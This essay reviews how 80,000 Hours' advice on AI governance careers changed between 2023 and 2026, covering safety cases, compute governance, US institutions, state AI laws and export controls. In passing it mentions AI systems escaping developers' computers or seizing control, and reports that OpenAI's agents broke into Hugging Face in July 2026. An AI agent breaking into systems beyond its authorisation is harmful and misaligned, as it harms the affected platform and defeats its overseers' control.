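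80,000 Hours listed several ways that someone working in policy might make things worse, whereas failing in many other careers just means achieving little. Winning support for a mediocre policy can use up the political will for a better one. Warning officials about AI may make them more suspicious of a rival country, especially if they mostly hear that the rival might develop it first. A policy can also have the opposite of its intended effect, or set a precedent that a dangerous government later exploits. Regulators can also suppress a technology that would have done a lot of good.

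People can also give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't. If a company's model passes a voluntary test for a few dangers, politicians may feel less pressure to legislate, even though nobody has checked for the others. In its 2026 review of US government careers, 80,000 Hours described how Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegal fentanyl. The laws had some good provisions, and 80,000 Hours didn't blame them for the deaths. But a legislature may be slow to pass a third big law on a problem when it has just passed two.

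The precautions in the 2023 text are mostly general. 80,000 Hours told readers to rule out actions that might have a big negative impact, avoid steps that are hard to reverse, and match their projects to their abilities. It also told them to get training, learn from people with experience, stay humble and follow cooperative norms. It warned them against being a "naive optimizer", someone who pursues one goal and neglects everything else that matters. Before speaking in public, it said, they should consult people they respect who might disagree with them about tactics.

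This advice is harder to follow in government than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours pointed out that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. Taken literally, the advice to avoid hard-to-reverse steps would rule out much legislation. It seems more useful to prefer laws that expire or come up for review. Waiting can also be hard to reverse if someone else writes the rules in the meantime. 80,000 Hours admitted that people in the field may never be sure whether they are doing harm. That makes criticism from outside effective altruism especially valuable, since colleagues who share the same assumptions are likely to miss the same mistakes.

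### The policy approaches added in 2024

By August 2024, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, the EU had passed its AI Act, the US had restricted exports of AI chips, and governments had held summits on AI. That month, 80,000 Hours updated the career review and added an overview of policy approaches under debate. It highlighted six of them in its announcement.

One approach is to create standards and evaluation protocols. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* explains that governments could develop industry-wide tests and measures to assess whether a system poses various risks. Such tests reduce risk only if someone has decided beforehand which results would stop a release.

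Governments could also require companies to prepare a safety case before they deploy a model, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer. According to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper on GovAI's website, safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. They will be harder to write for AI because engineers understand aircraft and reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

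Information security standards would require companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. A thief who copies the weights can ignore every rule that binds the developer. 80,000 Hours adds that good security can help stop a dangerous system from escaping the company's computers.

Clearer liability law would settle when companies have to pay for harm their models cause, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil has written about this. Liability probably works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes, since no company could pay for a catastrophe and the money would come too late anyway.

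Compute governance means regulating access to computing power or requiring safety features in chips. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so governments can track them more easily than software. This control weakens as developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips.

Societal adaptation means preparing the rest of society for AI that developers will release anyway. For example, hospitals and power companies could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted hacking, and governments could plan for job losses. This would matter even if the rules for developers worked fairly well, because some dangerous uses would probably still happen.

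### Why governance moved above technical research

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours also moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths, swapping it with AI safety technical research. It gave nine reasons for the change but did not estimate how big the difference between the two paths was.

Part of the case to people with technical skills was that many experts had become more excited about technical AI governance, which uses technical expertise to design or inform policy. 80,000 Hours also knew of many people with technical track records who had chosen governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Their choices are some evidence of this, since they had other good options. But 80,000 Hours gave no names or numbers, and people in a small field may all be following the same few opinions. The review also linked to an Open Philanthropy post about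 the governance talent it wanted to see, and disclosed the funding connection in a note.

Two years later, 80,000 Hours still described people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance. Although the organisation was encouraging people to enter the field, its assessment suggests that the new arrivals hadn't filled the gap.

Some of the change may also reflect how work is classified. 80,000 Hours called the boundary between the two fields blurry. Designing tests for dangerous capabilities could count as either, so growing enthusiasm for that work raises the ranking of whichever field includes it.

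80,000 Hours also reported a particularly large increase in governance jobs, and thought governments were more ready to act than a few years earlier. More jobs make the path realistic for more people, but don't necessarily mean that each job does more good. Another reason was the industry's resistance to regulation, which created a need for more advocates but also made them more likely to lose. In the week of the announcement, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order the following January. US states have since passed AI laws, but people who joined the field expecting steady federal progress were initially disappointed.

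80,000 Hours thought it had become clearer that governance staff inside AI organisations could play critical roles. This is slightly at odds with the more cautious advice about AI companies that it published at the same time, even though that advice made an exception for some governance jobs.

A stronger argument is that governance can reduce more kinds of risk. Research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend does little to stop a dictator from using an obedient system to stay in power. 80,000 Hours also mentioned catastrophic misuse and the possible suffering of digital minds. It thought these risks could plausibly account for most of the bad outcomes, but called this highly uncertain. Technical work helps against some misuse, since engineers can train a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. But a dictator who controls the developer can order the engineers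 to remove those refusals, and institutions are needed to prevent that.

80,000 Hours also argued that good strategic decisions could give technical researchers more time, and that even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make sure companies used it consistently. Brundage had made the second point in 2017. These are good reasons to have people working on governance, but they don't show that the next person should choose it. Extra time does little good if nobody uses it for safety research, and neither does a law requiring safety cases if nobody can write a convincing one. When two fields depend on each other like this, the next person will usually do more good in the less developed one. 80,000 Hours thought that was governance, and the ranking depends a lot on whether it was right.

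The swap should matter little to someone with a clear talent for either governance or technical research. 80,000 Hours still expected technical research to be the best option for many people who were a good fit for it, and being much better at one kind of work probably outweighs the difference between first and second place, though the size of that difference is unknown. The ranking matters more for people who could do either. In April 2026 the 80,000 Hours website still listed governance first in its menu of AI careers, although the menu may not be in ranked order.

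## New guidance on where to work, 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours ranked AI governance first, but readers still had to decide which job to take. In 2019, it had warned that someone could spend fifteen years reaching an office that turned out not to matter. Its US landscape guide, published in November 2025 and updated since, is meant to reduce that risk. The guide gives five heuristics for judging a job and names the institutions that look most promising.

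### The five heuristics

80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to worry less about whether a job involves AI and more about career capital, meaning whom they will meet, what they will learn and how later employers will see the job. An intern in Congress, for example, mostly answers phones but also learns how Congress works. Flexibility is also career capital, and working for one party, or even donating to a candidate, can reduce it.

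The next step is to work backwards from the risk that seems most important to a policy that would reduce it, and then to an institution that could bring about that policy. The institution needs power, which can be formal or informal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has formal power because it controls exports of advanced AI chips. A think tank has no such authority, but it has informal power if a senator's staff trust its advice. Formal powers are easy to look up, but finding out who has informal power usually means asking people who have worked in these institutions.

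For someone mainly worried about an AI system seizing control, one policy that 80,000 Hours suggests is to require safety evaluations before a company deploys a powerful system. This requires tests that work and a legal duty to run them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, develops tests, so a machine learning engineer might work there. A nationwide duty probably needs an act of Congress, so someone with more political skill might aim for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles industry standards. In November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. A staffer on an appropriations committee who got that doubled might do more for testing than either the engineer or the person at the Commerce Committee.

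The fourth heuristic is to prepare for policy windows, short periods when a previously blocked policy change becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. Nobody can learn a subject and build a network in six weeks, so people have to do both beforehand. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years.

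Wiblin applied the same idea to AI after the 2026 midterm elections. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wiblin thought that seriously slowing the AI race would probably take another shock at least as big, and that the response would depend on which proposals were already available. But a shock like that helps anyone who has a proposal ready, even a bad one.

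Personal fit is the last heuristic, and it can outweigh the others. Congress and the White House suit people who like a fast, social and political workplace, while agencies reward technical knowledge and patience with bureaucracy. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone unusually well suited to a role can have vastly more impact in it, and that poor fit often ends in burnout.

### Five types of institution

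| Institution | What it can do | What limits it | Getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Set priorities for agencies, act within hours, lead foreign policy | About 2,000 staff; a new president can reverse its decisions | Few people start here; about 10% of staff are political appointees |
| Federal agencies | Write and enforce detailed rules, fund research, buy AI systems | Slow procedures; they answer to both Congress and the president | Hiring is slow, though fellowships can bypass much of it |
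| Congress | Pass national laws, set the budget, question officials | Stand-alone bills rarely pass | Few formal credentials needed; jobs are nearly always partisan |
| State governments | Legislate quickly, set an example for other states | Congress can often override them | Less competition than for federal jobs |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply ideas, staff and political pressure | No formal authority | Open to junior people and often to non-citizens |

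The White House is the best place to be in a sudden crisis, but what it does quickly may not last. Biden expanded Trump's blacklisting of particular Chinese firms into broad restrictions on advanced chips, which Trump rolled back in 2025. A law is much harder to undo, but also harder to pass. Most policy changes have to be attached to a bill that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill, and many are weakened or dropped before it passes.

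80,000 Hours offers three rules of thumb for choosing among congressional offices:

- Senate offices usually matter more than House offices. There are only 100 senators, against 435 representatives, and each has a longer term, more committee seats and a larger staff. A single senator can also stall a bill.
- Committees usually matter more than the personal offices of individual members, because committees rewrite bills and decide whether they move forward. Staff in personal offices have to cover many subjects at once.
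- The majority party matters more than the minority, because it chairs the committees and decides which bills come up for a vote.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that "all else equal" is a major qualification. A job on a House committee and a job in a senator's personal office each follow one rule and break another, and there is no formula for choosing between them. Committee names can also be misleading. One House subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but according to 80,000 Hours it mostly deals with copyright and patents.

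The rule about majorities also goes out of date quickly. Democrats won decisively in November 2026, so some people who went to work for the minority party a year earlier are now better placed than those who followed the rule. People rarely switch parties in Congress, so it makes more sense for them to pick a party they can honestly work for and accept some years out of power.

Congress offers fast advancement, which is a big advantage for people who expect powerful AI soon. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, often with only a bachelor's degree. Campaigns are another way in. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours found that electoral politics requires no particular credentials, and a campaign worker whose candidate wins may get a job in the new office.

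Think tanks have the least predictable impact. Andrew Selee, a former executive of the Woodrow Wilson Center think tank in Washington, said that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if judged on getting policy implemented. Think tanks often have influence through their staff instead, because new administrations recruit from those that share their politics.

All five types of institution in the guide already exist, which may be a limitation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Luke Muehlhauser argued that most of the institutions needed for advanced AI, such as bodies to investigate AI incidents and check companies' safety claims, do not exist yet. Muehlhauser leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, so he knows what he could fund, though he has a reason to encourage applicants. For an experienced person, starting one of the missing institutions could be better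 than any job in the table.

### Do state laws survive?

The case for state work is that one capable hire can make a large difference, because many legislatures are controlled by a single party and move fast, and their small staffs have little technical expertise. Events over the last year or so have mostly supported this.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, it requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier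 developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Auditors can check whether a company has followed its published safety plan.

The five states that 80,000 Hours recommended in 2025 were California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. Its 2026 review of government work still named the same five in October, three months after Illinois had acted. Leaving out Illinois makes the list look slightly dated, but it is a good argument for the guide's advice to stay flexible.

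The main threat is that Congress can override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to weaken state rules through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a federal framework to replace them.

A year later, the order had not stopped the states from regulating AI. California's law had been in force since January 2026, New York had opened registration for developers, and Illinois had passed its law after the order came out. But Congress could still block state AI laws, and in November 2026 Wiblin was still urging it to leave them in place. The Illinois audits are probably most at risk, since the first isn't due until 2028, which gives Congress time to block them.

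A federal override of state AI laws would not necessarily waste the work that went into them. Congress might copy parts of those laws, and the people who drafted them would know what had gone wrong. 80,000 Hours still thinks federal work has greater potential impact, which seems right, but that matters less to someone who can get a job in Sacramento now and would wait years for one in Washington.

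### The 2026 reviews and the stress on implementation

During 2026, 80,000 Hours split its advice into narrower career reviews. A June copy of *Top career paths* still marked the reviews of US government work and policy research as "coming soon", and both were online by July. The review of technical governance cites a House vote of January 2026, so it dates from that month or later. "AI safety in national security" came out in November, soon after the midterms.

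The 2023 AI governance review was still online in June, when 80,000 Hours sent readers there while they waited for the new texts. The new texts reuse some of the old review's material, including its warnings about useless research and accidental harm. By November, the summary of the national security review directed readers to the narrower reviews instead of the general one. The old review seems to be gradually being replaced, but it is unclear whether 80,000 Hours will keep it, retire it or redirect its URL.

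The biggest change in emphasis is towards implementation. Brundage had thought it could wait, but 80,000 Hours now often considers it a bigger bottleneck than ideas. The change had begun by August 2024, when 80,000 Hours wrote that AI governance work was no longer mostly research into nascent ideas.

Its main example, the opioid laws, doesn't quite fit. Agencies could have carried out those laws perfectly and still missed the illegal fentanyl. The example is better evidence that legislators should write laws that officials can adapt when a threat changes.

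The technical governance review uses US chip export controls as an example. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months, 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials agreed on the goal, but they had written a rule that a good engineer could get around. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close another gap, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. Such votes suggest that there was enough political support. 80,000 Hours thinks governance needs more people who can read a hardware specification or an evaluation report and explain it to a senator's staff.

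A US–China agreement to pause training would run into the same difficulty. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British lab that builds tools for checking how AI chips are used. He told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this kind of verification. If the two countries made a deal next month, Milton said, they could verify it only by shutting data centres down. With better tools, the chips could keep running existing models while each side checked that nobody was training a new one. Milton has a commercial interest in this work, but the hardware does take a long time to design and test.

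The case for research concerns an earlier stage, building expertise before the government needs it. Researchers at CSET, the Washington think tank, began studying AI export controls and related subjects in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. 80,000 Hours writes that they were ready when the government needed expertise. They testified to Congress, and CSET's founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. The first chip restrictions came about three years after the research began.

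This is one success that 80,000 Hours picked out, and testimony shows that Congress was listening, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy was better. Still, the CSET and Nvidia examples together show that export controls needed someone to study them before there was any demand for them, and someone else to write a rule that Nvidia couldn't sidestep. The bottleneck depends on the policy. For export controls it is now mostly implementation, while for a pause agreement much of the basic engineering remains to be done.

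### Where the advice differs

In the 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours advised most people who want a policy career against doing a PhD, because it can take more than six years and is rarely worthwhile outside academia and some technical niches. It repeated this advice in *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* in February 2026, especially for readers who expected key decisions within a few years. Yet a few months later, its review of government work called PhDs in relevant fields particularly useful in Washington, along with law degrees and policy master's degrees, because they are often required or preferred for senior roles.

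The two texts mostly address different questions. A PhD is an asset to someone who already has one, but a six-year PhD begun in autumn 2026 would end in 2032. If the main decisions come within three to five years of the guide's publication, they will be over by 2030. For readers who have yet to start a PhD, 80,000 Hours suggested a shorter or part-time master's degree, a fellowship or a job in Congress. It made exceptions for people already doing a PhD, shorter British programmes and particular executive branch jobs where a doctorate is valued. The government review would be clearer if it repeated the warning about time.

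Even the shorter routes may now be slow. The guide advised most people to keep building some career capital unless they were confident that AGI was fairly likely by 2027. By autumn 2026, Wiblin reported that many technical staff thought AI could take over AI research and development as early as the following year. He thought the new Congress might sit during the two most important years in AI's development. Someone who starts as an intern now and rises quickly would become influential around the end of that period. If Wiblin is right, the most useful recruits are people who already have relevant experience, and beginners would mainly be useful if AI takes longer to develop.

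Advice on the Defense Department has also shifted. The guide's conclusion names Defense and Commerce among the especially promising departments. The 2026 review of government work lists Defense as relevant but warns of "significant potential for harm", and 80,000 Hours adds that it hasn't recommended many roles there. In November, the national security review made a fuller case for this kind of work, because defence spending influences what AI companies build and few people in the field understand the full range of risks from advanced AI. But staff may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI, and may have no colleagues whose main concern is safety.

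This shows a limit of the heuristic about power, which helps people find an influential office but not judge what they could do with the influence. Someone considering a defence job would be sensible to ask which decisions it involves and whether a junior person could object to any of them.

Some of the named programmes and offices have also changed. 80,000 Hours still listed the cancelled Presidential Management Fellowship in its government review in June 2026, but had removed it by October. An executive order renamed the Defense Department the Department of War in September 2025, as the guide notes. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours referred to CAISI as "CAISSI", evidently because the name had changed again. 80,000 Hours warns that such recommendations age quickly, so it's worth checking that a programme still exists before planning a year around it.

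### Did readers enter AI policy?

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published a figure for how many readers took AI policy jobs because of its advice. In late 2026 it said thousands of people had changed careers because of its work, but it didn't break this down by field.

80,000 Hours' more detailed figures cover all its subjects together. It knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It thought the true number of job board placements might be up to three times what it had tracked. Its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, ran 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025. 80,000 Hours learned of about 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, roughly one for every 20 searches.

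A later survey asked 91 organisations about the job board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported about 181 new placements, with board users making up around 21% of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. This is decent evidence that employers find good people through the board, but weaker evidence of impact, since many of those people might have found the same job another way or taken another that was just as useful.

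In the 2024 EA Survey, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. But respondents were already involved in effective altruism, so the survey would miss most readers who ignored the advice or tried policy and left.

In a discussion of its *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, the organisation said that much of its impact data contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses that it can't share. That is a good reason not to publish individual cases, but 80,000 Hours could still publish a count of people who entered AI policy. A better test would use the advising service, which received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. 80,000 Hours could compare applicants who narrowly got a call with those who narrowly missed one, by counting how many in each group were working in AI policy three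 years later.
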